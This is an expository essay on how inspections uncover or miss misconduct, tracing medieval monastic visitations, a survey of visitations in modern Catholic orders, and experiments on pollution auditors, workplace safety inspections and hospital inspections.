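Cistercian visitors came more often than bishops did, though they may have been lenient towards habits that their own monks shared, such as the private cells at Hailes. Monks complained that some visitors were too harsh and that others took bribes. Many abbots disliked the travelling. In 1210 the order's General Chapter reprimanded the abbot of Fountains in Yorkshire for sending two monks to Lyse, his daughter house in Norway, instead of going himself. The two monks then faced accusations of abusing their position. Two years later the General Chapter admitted that Lyse was too far away and gave the duty to the abbey of Alvastra.

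### What members disclosed

Much of what visitors wrote down was mundane. In October 1256 Rigaud visited a priory of six Benedictine monks at Le Désert. They ate meat freely, ignored the fasts and confessed too seldom. They had no copy of the Rule, so he told the prior to buy one or have one written out. At a convent of 45 the following year, he noted that the nuns kept silence badly and that the abbess ate in her own room with a few regular companions.

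Jessopp's *Visitations of the Diocese of Norwich* prints records from 1492 to 1532, which contain many complaints about money and upkeep. Heads of houses presented no accounts, farm buildings fell into ruin, and nobody taught the younger monks grammar. St Benet's Abbey had so many dogs that no scraps were left for the poor. Monks often complained that their allowances came late, and The Spectator points out with some amusement that a strict reading of the Rule would have left them with no pocket money at all. The monks were revealing a breach of the Rule, apparently without noticing, and an inspector who asked only about misconduct would probably have missed it.

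Other disclosures were much more serious. At Dorchester Abbey in 1441, Alnwick heard that the abbot had committed adultery with five women, and that one of the canons had fathered a child and bought off his mistress's husband with a pension. Bryan (2002) gives these cases in *Periculum animarum*, a study of bishops' registers from seven English dioceses, but also found that many visitation records list no breaches.

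Members seem to have spoken most readily about what harmed them. A head who sold the timber and kept no accounts made everyone poorer, so they had good reason to tell the bishop. They had less reason to report a forbidden comfort that the whole house enjoyed, although devout or quarrelsome monks sometimes did.

### Whether the same faults came back

Peterborough Abbey was one of the largest monasteries in the Lincoln diocese, and Thompson follows it through four sets of records over fourteen years. The 1432 record is a set of injunctions from William Gray, Alnwick's predecessor, while the later records include notes of what the monks said. Corrodies, which appear in the table, were rights to board and lodging at the abbey's expense, often sold for cash.

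| Fault recorded at Peterborough | 1432 | 1437 | 1442 | 1446 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting up or drinking late | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Poor attendance at services | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Timber improperly sold or given away | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrodies improperly sold or granted | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accounts missing or not audited | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Abbot accused of adultery | No | No | No | Yes |

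In 1432 the abbot, John Depyng, admitted that he could not manage, and Gray put the abbey's affairs in the hands of four senior monks. By 1437 the monks' share of the abbey's income was in better order. More of them ate together in the common hall, which saved money, and they were contributing from their private allowances to the poorer offices of the house. But Depyng had regained control of his own share, about £700 a year. His stewards said he had since run up debts of 300 marks (£200). His ventures included a windmill and a crop of rapeseed for oil, and he had lent £40 to his brother.

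The comparison suggests that Gray's reform worked where someone on site enforced it, and lapsed where the abbot escaped supervision. But much of the evidence comes from the prior, who had sat on the committee and had an interest in saying so.

Alnwick put the prior in charge of everything, and Depyng resigned in 1438. At the next visit, in 1442, the prior said that all was well, and almost all of the other 34 monks agreed. They were keeping the injunctions, though some grumbled about a ban on drinking in the town. Four years later the old faults were back. Many monks testified that the new abbot, Richard Assheton, had affairs with three married women, and accused him of wandering the town at night in layman's clothes. Two of the women denied the affairs, according to Bryan, but their husbands still had to take them away from the neighbourhood.

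Assheton had already been abbot for about four years when the monks gave their good report in 1442, so they may have been covering for him. But in 1446 they said he had presented no accounts for four years, so that failure would have begun around the time of the 1442 visit. The simplest reading is that the abbey really had improved and then got worse.

The pattern was different at Walsingham Priory in Norfolk, a house of Austin canons (priests who lived together under a rule) that had grown rich from pilgrims. Victoria County History's *Houses of Austin canons* (1906) calls it the most disorderly house in the diocese, so its troubles were not typical. In 1494 the canons made only minor complaints, and the bishop ordered the officials to keep regular accounts. The cellarer's account for 1495–6 survives, and a history of the priory reproduced by Walsingham Anglican Medieval suggests that it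 resulted from this order.

No record survives of another visit for twenty years. In July 1514 the bishop questioned the prior, William Lowth, and 31 canons separately. They said Lowth took money and jewels from the pilgrims' chapel at night, and that a farmer he struck had died within a month. The canons accused each other of drinking at night and sleeping through services. The bishop appointed the prior of nearby Westacre to supervise Lowth, who soon resigned.

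The next visitor, in 1520, found that fourteen canons were defying the new prior, Richard Vowell. Six refused to accept new statutes from the bishop, and eight were disobedient in other ways. By 1526 the complaints were mainly about bad food and the lack of a teacher. In 1532 Vowell produced his accounts and an inventory, and every canon said that all was well except William Race, who complained that the food was poor and that two canons missed the early service.

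Changes of leadership seem to have mattered more than injunctions at both houses. Peterborough recovered after one abbot left and declined under the next, while Walsingham became calmer over eighteen years under a single prior. Bishops found it difficult to remove the head of a house, and they could not expel a bad monk, because his vows bound him to the religious life. When Lowth left Walsingham, he became prior of Westacre, which was in disorder by 1520.

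### How houses defeated inspection

A few houses refused to cooperate. In 1440 the abbot of Leicester would not show Alnwick any documents, apparently because he thought his abbey exempt. Alnwick declared him disobedient, declined to hear his evidence and questioned the canons anyway. One of the charges against the abbot was that he practised necromancy, and by refusing to cooperate he may have lost his chance to answer it.

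Refusing visitation worked better for houses with powerful protectors. In the early 1430s the prior of Binham, which belonged to the exempt abbey of St Albans, refused to receive Alnwick, then bishop of Norwich. Alnwick retaliated by making the prior a tax collector, but St Albans took up the case and won.

Resistance to visitation could be violent. Legal History Miscellany's *Resisting Visitation in Late Medieval England* recounts that in 1475 the abbot of Bermondsey had a visitor seized inside the church and locked up. The visitor had no lawful authority there and was acting for a French priory that wanted to regain control of Bermondsey and its income. Refusing to admit an inspector therefore did not always mean that a house had something to hide.

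It was safer to admit the bishop and tell him nothing than to refuse him entry. The usual formula was *omnia bene*, "all is well". The Spectator reports direct statements in the Norwich records that monks had agreed beforehand to keep quiet. At Bromehill, the prior and canons all testified that everything was in order, but the bishop had evidently learned something from another source, because he ordered them to set up a prison with stocks and chains and to stay out of taverns.

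Heads of houses also threatened their members. Before the 1514 visit to Walsingham, Lowth warned the canons that he would take charge again once the bishop had gone and then see what they deserved. Walsingham Anglican's *Medieval Monks* (2025), which translates parts of the record, says the bishop afterwards forbade him to threaten anyone over what they had said. Canons spoke anyway, perhaps because so many disliked Lowth that each could expect others to speak.

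According to a petition that two canons of Cartmel Priory wrote in gaol, the prior imprisoned one of them, William Hoton, just before a visitation in the 1490s, and the other canons told the visitor nothing. Hoton and the second petitioner, Miles Bery, later went to London to complain. They said the prior had them arrested there as runaways and sued them for invented debts of £1,050. The prior maintained that the evidence against him was fabricated. By 1504 Bery had replaced him as prior.

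Historians know about these threats only because somebody reported them. Where intimidation succeeded completely, the clerk would have written *omnia bene* ("all is well"), and the record would look the same as that of a well-run house.

A bishop had to announce his visit if he wanted everyone to be at home, but the announcement gave the head of the house time to call the members together and tell them what to say. The warning was less help in hiding an empty treasury or a ruined barn. This may be one reason the registers contain so much about money and buildings, though members also cared about them.

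### What the registers leave out

Bishops wrote down faults because they wanted to see at the next visit whether the house had corrected them. A house in good order usually got a line or two. Dolnikowski therefore warns that anyone who takes the registers at face value will think medieval monasteries worse than they were. Some accusations were probably also false, since some monks were unpopular and many houses had factions. At Wymondham, for example, the prior snatched a dish from a servant who was carrying it to the abbot's table and broke a monk's clavichord. A charge from one side of such a quarrel needed more support than usual.

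Visitors had prejudices too. Bryan points out that everyone who kept these records was a man committed to celibacy. Bishops worried more about nuns leaving the cloister or talking to men than about similar conduct by monks, and they sent disruptive nuns to other houses more often than disruptive monks. A larger number of orders to nuns therefore does not show that nuns broke more rules.

Many records have also been lost. Thompson thinks Alnwick's notes survived only because nobody made fair copies of his injunctions, so clerks never threw the drafts away. For many other visits only the injunctions survive, so nobody can compare them with what the members said. The registers also contain almost nothing about the exempt orders, which by the thirteenth century included the Cluniacs and Premonstratensians as well as the Cistercians.

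Historians have argued over how to read injunctions that recur in almost the same words. Some thought they were set phrases that a bishop left to show he had visited. Thompson argued that they were adapted to each house, citing the many crossings-out and additions in Alnwick's drafts. A clerk would take a standard clause, cut whatever did not apply, and adjust the rest to match the disclosures. Except in a few minor cases, each order corresponds to something a member had said. This is good evidence for Alnwick's diocese in the 1440s, but other bishops may have taken less care, and even Alnwick once reissued an earlier set of injunctions with only one new paragraph.

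If the orders did respond to real complaints, their repetition suggests that correction had failed. In 1284 the archbishop of Canterbury forbade the nuns of Godstow, near Oxford, to talk to the university's scholars. In 1434 the bishop of Lincoln ordered an end to the scholars' visits, and in 1442 the abbess told Alnwick that she still could not keep them out. Her complaint shows that the repeated order was more than a formula, but not that the trouble was continuous, since 150 years separate the first order from the second.

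Nobody has an independent record of what went on in these houses, so the share of breaches that visitors discovered is unknown. The registers show that private questioning could bring out serious accusations against powerful people, even after threats, but not how often it failed to do so.

### The royal visitation of 1535 and 1536

After Henry VIII broke with Rome and made himself head of the English church, he sent his own visitors to the monasteries, including the exempt ones. His chief minister, Thomas Cromwell, organised the visitations, and a small group of lawyers and clerics toured England and Wales between the summer of 1535 and early 1536. Parliament then passed the Suppression Act of 1536, under which the Crown closed the smaller monasteries and took their property.

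The visitors' best-known document is the *Compendium Compertorum*, or digest of findings, which covers the diocese of Norwich and a tour of the north. It lists sexual offences house by house, along with "superstitions", founders, income, debts, and monks who wanted release from their vows. Shaw (2003), in *The Compendium Compertorum and the Making of the Suppression Act of 1536*, traced how it was compiled. The visitors entered their results in an Act Book. In September 1535, while the court was at Winchester, the government widened the definition of sexual crime for the visitors to use. Someone then edited the Act Book's contents into the *Compendium* and, in Shaw's view, manipulated the accusations to help the Suppression Act through Parliament.

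In 1532 the bishop's visitor to Walsingham heard that all was well. Early in 1536 two royal visitors, Thomas Legh and John ap Rice, recorded that six canons had confessed to breaking their vow of chastity. That was about a quarter of the house, judging by the twenty-two members who signed an acceptance of the king's supremacy in 1534. The Victoria County History doubts the confessions. It also counts the annual "fee" that Prior Vowell paid Cromwell among the sums Cromwell extracted from threatened houses.

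The two reports could both be accurate, because the visitors asked different questions. Jessopp, whom The Spectator quotes, argued that a bishop came to hear complaints and never expected people to confess their own sins. The royal visitors pressed each person to confess, and wrote down the offence however long ago it had happened. A canon who had lapsed once, twenty years earlier, would appear in the *Compendium* but not in the bishop's notes. But the canons may have hidden things from the bishop, or the royal visitors may have invented some of the confessions. The reviewer had hoped that the Norwich records would settle whether the charges of 1536 were true, but found them very little help.

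Victorian and early twentieth-century historians tended to divide over the visitors along religious lines. J. A. Froude and G. G. Coulton, who wrote from the Protestant side, largely defended them, while the Catholic abbot Francis Gasquet called them untrustworthy bullies. Most scholars now follow the account by David Knowles, himself a monk, who judged in 1959 that the visitors were dishonourable and the sexual charges unproven. In 1995 R. W. Hoyle went further and called the visitors' findings worthless.

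Shaw disagrees with parts of this. He says that Knowles relied on a printed summary of the *Compendium* without examining the original. He argues that the visitors' main task was to get religious houses to accept the king's supremacy, and that they had a genuine duty to reform the houses. Some of the visitors' letters were favourable. In January 1536 one visitor praised the monks of Ramsey, and another, Richard Layton, told Cromwell that some of his injunctions could have no effect at Durham because the monks there were blameless. Shaw concedes that bribery or patronage might explain such praise, and Layton's uncle was bishop of Durham.

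Shaw also asks why the visitors would have lied in reports that only Cromwell and the king would read. That argument is less persuasive, because people often tell a patron what he wants to hear. But the favourable letters suggest that the visitors did not invent scandal everywhere they went. If Shaw is right about the editing, some of the distortion came after the visitors had finished their questioning, so even an honest visitor could not have prevented it.

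## A survey of visitations in present-day Catholic orders

Catholic orders still inspect their houses by questioning every member in private, but they keep the records confidential even when the people in them are long dead. As a result, historians know more about what the monks of Peterborough told their bishop in 1446 than about what monks tell visitors now. To get around this confidentiality, Inauen and colleagues surveyed communities in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. They compared what each community used its visitations for with whether it had a record of misconduct.

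### How a modern visitation runs

The Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* requires superiors to visit the houses of their order at set times. Members must answer a visitor's legitimate questions truthfully, and nobody may divert them from doing so or obstruct the visit. William Lowth, who threatened the canons of Walsingham before the visitation of 1514, would have broken this rule. The *Code* also forbids superiors to induce members to reveal their conscience. Visitors are usually superiors themselves, so presumably they can ask a monk what goes on in the house but should not press him to confess his own sins, as Cromwell's visitors did.

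Visitors always announce a visit. Some send a questionnaire beforehand, which, as Inauen and colleagues note, gives members time to reflect and perhaps also to conceal. After an opening church service, the visitors talk at length with the head of the community and then with each member, and they take part in the community's religious life. They ask about problems, successes and how members get on with each other. They also examine the finances, increasingly with the help of professional accountants. In a community of about a dozen, the visit takes three to seven days, which is far more time per person than a medieval bishop could usually give.

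The visitors discuss their findings with the head of the community and then present them to all its members, who negotiate over what to change. Often the second-in-command, such as the prior, then has to make sure that the changes happen. This puts someone who lives in the community in charge of the changes, but a prior may find it hard to enforce a change that his abbot dislikes. Some orders also hold a meeting a few months later to review progress.

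Monastic leaders told the researchers that visitations work only if members trust the visitor. Many orders instruct visitors to criticise in a brotherly way, without humiliating or pressuring anyone, and require them to keep what they learn secret. The Franciscans' statutes forbid a visitor to reveal the names of friars he has learned something harmful about. As worded, this clause protects the accused friars, and it may or may not also protect those who spoke. It may encourage a friar to mention a colleague's drinking, since the colleague will not be publicly disgraced. But if visitors applied it without exception, it would also shield a friar who had committed a crime against a child.

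A visitor may have jobs besides inspection. Franciscans must change residence at least every nine years, and their superiors use the visitors' reports to decide where each friar goes next. A friar who wants a particular posting therefore has a reason to make a good impression on the visitor.

Orders run their visits in much the same way but differ greatly in what the visitors examine. Some visitors look only at spiritual and communal life and leave the accounts to someone else, while others concentrate on business, recruitment and funding. The survey compared communities by what their visitors examined.

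### What the researchers measured

Inauen and colleagues approached 216 male communities and received 106 usable questionnaires. Leaders filled in 73% of these, and other officials, such as those in charge of finance or education, another 19%. The sample is given as 106 communities in the abstract of an earlier manuscript, but as 96 in that of the published article. According to the published text, the researchers excluded ten questionnaires from the analysis because they lacked some of the necessary answers.

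Respondents gave two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how important visitations were for controlling finances and economic activity, and one for how important they were for controlling rules and spiritual life. The researchers treated the financial rating as a measure of output control. They treated the other as a measure of process and clan control, because nobody can measure the results of prayer. Rules and spiritual life scored 4.13 on average, and finances 3.46. Contemplative communities gave more weight to rules and spiritual life, while those that depended on their own businesses gave more weight to finances. Benedictine abbeys, many of which own enterprises such as breweries or publishing houses, scored especially high on financial control.

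The researchers then divided the communities into two groups of almost equal size by which kind of control had priority. Because the average score for rules was so much higher, some communities in the finance group probably rated the two kinds of control about equally.

To measure misconduct, the researchers searched press reports on the 2010 sexual abuse scandals in the Catholic Church in German-speaking countries. They left out offenders who had acted alone and found that 14 of the 106 communities had serious cases, with substantial numbers of victims and perpetrators. They also used the questionnaire, in which they asked leaders about their community's biggest problems and its most recent serious one. About 20 answers described a severe rule violation, such as broken vows or wasted assets. The researchers combined these violations with the abuse cases to form a wider measure of misconduct.

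### Less misconduct where visitors looked at communal life

Communities that gave priority to rules and spiritual life had less misconduct than those in the finance group. On the wider measure, the regression coefficient was B = −2.15 (p < .01), after adjustment for type of order, country, size, average age and work with young people. Inauen and colleagues report this in the published version as an odds ratio of 0.116, meaning the odds of misconduct were about one-ninth of those in otherwise similar finance-group communities. If a community in the finance group had a 40% chance of misconduct, a similar one in the other group would have about a 7% chance.

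Misconduct was also rarer where visits strengthened members' faith and identity (B = −2.93, p < .05). This measure came from an open question about what else visitations were for. Leaders most often mentioned better communication (10 times), followed by strengthening the community (6 times). A leader who wrote nothing presumably counted as having unsupportive visits, so the measure may partly reflect how much effort leaders put into the form.

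The published averages and correlations are detailed enough to work out the approximate numbers of communities behind these results, before any statistical adjustment.

| Communities | Total | With an abuse scandal | With a scandal or severe rule violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority to rules and spiritual life | 49 | 2 | 6 |
| Priority to finances | 47 | 11 | 18 |
| Visits strengthened identity | 28 | 2 | 2 |
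| Visits not described this way | 68 | 11 | 22 |

The contrast is large even in the raw numbers, so the statistical adjustment did not create it. But it depends on very few communities. If three of the eleven scandal-hit communities in the finance group had rated rules a little higher, the abuse figures would have been 5 out of 52 and 8 out of 44, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The evidence on how often to visit is weaker. When only abuse was counted, longer gaps between visits were associated with more scandals, but only at the 10% significance level and only after adjustment for other factors. On the wider measure, frequency had no significant effect. On average, visitors came to Jesuit communities every 1.2 years, Capuchin communities every 2.4 years and Benedictine communities every 5.3 years. According to Inauen and colleagues, the scandals hit Jesuit and Benedictine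 institutions hardest, although among the six orders for which they give averages, the Jesuits had the most frequent visits and the Benedictines the least.

### Reasons to doubt the result

The analysis of abuse estimated the effects of 12 factors from about 13 affected communities. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten cases per factor, and with only about one, the estimates become unstable. For instance, in the full model the estimated odds of an abuse scandal in a German community are 65 times those in a Swiss one, with a standard error of 156. All three results about visitations and abuse are significant only at the 10% level in that model. The wider measure has about 24 affected communities, which is still few. Inauen and colleagues call the study exploratory and acknowledge the small number of abuse cases.

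The survey also measured what leaders thought visitations were for, which may differ from what visitors did. A leader might rate the control of spiritual life highly because he thinks he ought to, while his monks remember a visitor who spent the week on the accounts. Most of the information on rule violations also came from the leaders, who may have had something to hide.

The survey's timing makes the answers harder to interpret. Inauen and colleagues say that the communities answered a few months before the scandals became public, but also that the survey ran from November 2009 to April 2010 and that the revelations shocked the German public in the spring of 2010. According to the earlier manuscript, questionnaires arrived until July. Some leaders therefore probably answered while journalists were investigating religious houses, which may have led them to rate the control of rules more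 highly or keep quiet about their own problems.

Much of the abuse behind the 2010 scandals may also have happened decades before the questionnaire, which covered current practice. The researchers say that visitations shifted during the twentieth century from mere control towards support. A community could therefore have had strict financial visits when the abuse took place and supportive ones by 2009, or the reverse.

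Cause and effect may run the other way too. If a community has wasted its assets, its visitors will naturally look harder at the books, and wasted assets counted as a rule violation. A harmonious community may find its visits supportive because there is little to criticise.

The survey counted only reported misconduct, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use visitation to find hidden breaches. Like the medieval registers, it cannot distinguish good behaviour from successful concealment. Inauen and colleagues concede that victims in communities with strong clan control may be less likely to come forward because they still feel an obligation to the order, which would make those communities look better than they are.

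Since all the orders interviewed their members individually, the survey cannot show what the interviews add. Testing this would require comparable communities where visitors checked the accounts and watched the services but interviewed nobody in private. The results give some reason to think that the subject of the interviews matters, since a visitor who spends a week asking about the brewery's turnover may never hear about the school.

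### Why visitations failed to stop the abuse

Inauen and colleagues assume that many members of the affected communities knew about the abuse and suppressed or concealed it. If so, visitors had probably interviewed, in private, members who knew and whom canon law obliged to answer truthfully. Either these members said nothing, or they spoke and the order did not act effectively. Outsiders cannot find out which happened more often because the records are closed. The two failures need different remedies, since better interviews would not help an order that did not act on what it heard.

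The researchers' main explanation is loyalty. Monks train rigorously and then live together for life, which makes their communities close-knit. Members may protect each other when they should not, and treat some subjects as taboo. Senior clergy ignored abuse because they wanted to preserve the Church's reputation above all else, and the separation between church law and state law made matters less transparent. Visitors could have brought an outside view, but the orders did not always carry out visitations consistently, and visitors who concentrated on finances could not counteract the pressure inside the community.

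The earlier manuscript adds that the affected communities "counted too strongly on clan control". This remark concerns how communities controlled their members between visits, so it does not contradict the finding that outside visitors' attention to process and clan control was associated with less misconduct. The published article omits the remark but keeps the rest of the explanation.

The explanation is plausible and fits the raw numbers, since 11 of the 13 affected communities in the analysis were in the finance group. But the survey did not measure groupthink, taboos or the conduct of senior clergy, and the researchers say their account needs verification. They also give little attention to the visitors' own stake in the order's reputation.

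### The long lives of Benedictine abbeys

Some of the same researchers had earlier measured good governance very differently, by how long monasteries lasted. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008; published in a journal in 2010) covers all 133 Benedictine abbeys for men that had ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. The researchers ignored the years before 1000, when a distinct Benedictine order had not yet developed, left out temporary closures, and counted an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two. This gave 150 foundations with an average life of 463 years.

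Forty of the foundations, about 26%, ended because of internal failures. Mismanagement, usually a combination of poor discipline, insolvency and a shortage of recruits, ended 13% of all foundations. Another 7% ended through failures of control, including hostile takeovers, and 6% became collegiate churches, whose members could own property and had more freedom. Outside forces such as the Reformation and the secularisation of church property closed 53%. Another 4% closed voluntarily, and 17% still existed. The most recent closure for internal reasons was in 1862.

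These abbeys lasted more than four centuries on average, but a house with land and a steady income can survive a great deal of misconduct, so their long lives do not show that monks kept the rules. The monks of Hailes lived in forbidden private cells for generations without the abbey collapsing. Rost and colleagues acknowledge that an abbey's excessive wealth or bad reputation may have contributed to closures that they attribute to outside forces, in which case 26% is too low a figure for closures caused by failures of governance. However, they regard it as a maximum, because not every conversion into a collegiate church was such a failure.

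Rost and colleagues credit the abbeys' stability more to internal controls than to inspection. A candidate spends a few months living in the monastery, a year as a novice and three years under temporary vows, and the community must approve him before he becomes a full member. Full members vote on important business and elect the abbot. Shared values and daily life together provide much of the remaining control. Visitors come every four or five years and ask about discipline, personal relationships and the abuse of authority as well as money. They think such outside control matters most when the internal checks fail, for example when an abbot and his monks enrich themselves together. But the study has no comparison group of abbeys without visitations, so it cannot separate the effect of visitations from that of elections, careful selection or good farmland.

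As further evidence that internal failures had become rare, Rost and colleagues cite an interview with Benno Malfèr, who had been chief visitor of the Swiss Benedictines for eight years. He remembered no mismanagement, failures of control or leaders enriching themselves. A search of recent press coverage of Benedictine abbeys in the region supported him. Two years later, the abuse scandals hit Benedictine institutions in the German-speaking countries especially hard. Malfèr may have been right about the Swiss abbeys, since Switzerland had relatively few scandals, and about the failures he was asked to recall. But an inspector who recalled no trouble and a lack of bad press were poor evidence about what members had not disclosed.

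### Whether other organisations should copy the method

Rost and colleagues suggest that shareholders' representatives could make periodic visitations to companies to examine the firm's culture, relations between employees and managers, and any abuse of authority. They base this suggestion mainly on psychological research and the example of the abbeys. In the later survey, Inauen and colleagues had no data to test statistically whether considerate inspection protects members' motivation, and relied on interviews and the orders' own rules.

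Both groups warn against simple imitation. Rost and colleagues name three dangers of the monastic model. Strong shared values can lead to groupthink, a close-knit group may trust a dominant leader too much, and lifelong commitment makes leaving very hard. They advise companies to encourage commitment without trapping people, and to recruit from varied backgrounds. Inauen and colleagues do not recommend a one-to-one transfer, because organisations differ too much in purpose, size and circumstances. Neither group tested visitations outside the Church.

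## Experiments on inspection and confidential questioning

The survey of Catholic orders could not show what visitations caused, because nobody had randomly assigned communities to different kinds of visit. Studies of modern inspections have come closer, though each tested only one part of the process. In India, economists changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors of polluting factories. In California, the state picked workplaces for safety inspection at random, so economists could measure how inspections affected injuries. Harvard researchers compared patient deaths in US hospitals during inspection weeks with deaths in the surrounding weeks. In Bangladesh, economists changed how interviewers recorded what garment workers said about their supervisors.

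None of these studies compared inspections with and without private interviews, so they do not show directly what the interviews add. Only the Indian team could check whether auditors' reports were accurate, because it could compare them with chemical measurements.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat produces about a fifth of India's manufacturing output and contains three of the country's five most polluted rivers. A 1996 court order requires plants likely to pollute heavily to commission an outside environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution, and sends a report to the state regulator. The written rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

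*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that nobody involved trusted the audit results. Auditors and plants told the researchers that $200 to $300 would buy a report. Plants said they paid about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about $800, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Companies sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator ignored them, but lost.

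The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. For each plant under the new rules, they picked the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. The remaining plants went on hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of these plants without warning the auditors.

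| | Plant hires the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' over repeat readings within the limit, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

"Just under" in the table means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors hired by the plants reported 93% of the particle readings as within the limit, but 59% of the repeat measurements were above it. A reading slightly below the limit probably attracted less attention from the regulator than a very low one. Making up a reading was also cheaper than taking a real one, which may be why auditors reported readings just under the limit even for some very clean plants.

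The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from switching to more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also emitting less pollution than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This was a substantial difference, since one standard deviation for organic waste in water was nearly seven times the legal limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

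The regulator's enforcement habits explain this pattern. It rarely took severe action against a plant slightly over the limit, but when readings were more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity over 70% of the time. Honest reports changed behaviour where a plant had reason to fear such penalties. A regulator that ignored small breaches had a similar problem to a bishop who could not remove a bad abbot, because in both cases an accurate finding had little consequence for the offender.

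Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could take the higher pay without doing better work, and even with checks, they would profit from a reputation for leniency if they still needed the plant's business. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But the bonus began at the same time at every plant under the new rules, so this evidence is weaker than the rest.

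The experiment has other limits. Roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year under either system, and Duflo and colleagues think these included some especially dirty plants. The experiment ran for only two years, and they warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The market was also unusually bad, with fees too low to pay for the work. Large audit firms with valuable reputations may behave better, though they doubt that reputation alone is enough, given the recent record of the concentrated US markets.

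For audits of conduct, the result is good evidence that an auditor whom the client selects and pays may report what the client wants, and that this can be corrected. Repeat measurement is harder to apply to such audits. A second visitor who questioned the monks of Peterborough ten days after the first could have caught a clerk who wrote *omnia bene* over their complaints, but would not have detected a lie that the monks told both visitors.

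### Whether a visit changes later conduct

Safety inspectors usually go where accidents have happened. A workplace with an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, inspected or not, so a simple before-and-after comparison makes inspections look more effective than they are. California selected some workplaces for inspection at random, which removes this problem. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. According to the US Department of Labor's summary, they looked at how each group changed over time.

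Levine (2012) told Congress that inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the comparison group. The average injury therefore cost about a fifth less after an inspection, so inspections may have prevented severe accidents in particular. However, a few very expensive injuries can strongly affect total costs, so the 26% figure is probably less certain than it looks. Managers might also have discouraged workers from claiming after an inspection, but severe injuries are hard to hide, and fewer claims for minor injuries would have raised the average cost.

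Levine and his co-authors found no sign that inspections harmed employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firms' survival, although opponents of workplace regulation say that it destroys jobs. Scientific American's *Job Killer?* notes that the inspected firms did slightly better on several of these measures. With about 400 firms in each group, the researchers could have missed a small loss. They estimated that similar inspections nationwide would save about $6 billion, assuming that firms elsewhere would respond like those in California.

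The comparison isolates the effect of an actual visit. The total effect of having inspectors could be larger, because firms in the comparison group also knew that an inspector might come, and some presumably took precautions. An inspector may impose a fine, point out a hazard that nobody had noticed, or make managers nervous about the next visit. The injury figures do not show which of these mattered, or whether anything workers said to the inspector made a difference.

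Random selection also sent many inspectors to ordinary workplaces. The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that directed inspectors to the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, where injury rates were two to four times the national average. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes the study as a large trial across many sites. The trial addresses whether inspections also work when regulators aim them at the workplaces with the worst records, which the California study could not address.

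### Conduct while the inspector is in the building

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, makes unannounced week-long inspections every 18 to 36 months. Losing accreditation can damage a hospital's reputation or even close it. According to AcademyHealth's commentary on the research, hospitals now often train staff in "survey readiness", and employees know when the inspectors have arrived.

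In a 2017 paper, Michael Barnett and colleagues at Harvard used these surprise visits to measure how much staff improve while inspectors are present. They examined nearly 2,000 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, and compared patients admitted during the inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. All the patients were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. The two groups had similar characteristics, illnesses and procedures, as expected if the timing of visits was close to random.

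| Patients who died within 30 days of admission | Other weeks | Inspection week |
|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.21% | 7.03% |
| Major teaching hospitals | 6.41% | 5.93% |

After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the difference across all hospitals was 0.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. If this is right, about 290 fewer of the 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks died within a month than otherwise would have, though the number could be anywhere from about 25 to 540. When the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, the real dates gave a larger fall in deaths than 99.5% of the shuffled ones, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

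It is much less clear what staff did differently. Inspectors examine infection control and other safety practices, but the researchers found no significant change in rates of a common hospital infection, in deaths after cardiac arrest or in two standard measures of patient safety. Anupam Jena, one of the team, told Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* that closer attention during the week may have improved doctors' decisions, and suggested that hospitals try to reduce distractions. Barnett compared the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police car. AcademyHealth cautions that the study was observational, found a small effect and covered only Medicare patients.

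Overall, deaths fell by less than 2% of the usual rate. Staff behaviour may have changed much more than that, enough to mislead an auditor, because most hospital deaths have little to do with how attentive the staff are that week. The improvement also disappeared once the inspectors left. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections* reports that the Joint Commission responded by urging hospitals to treat every week like inspection week.

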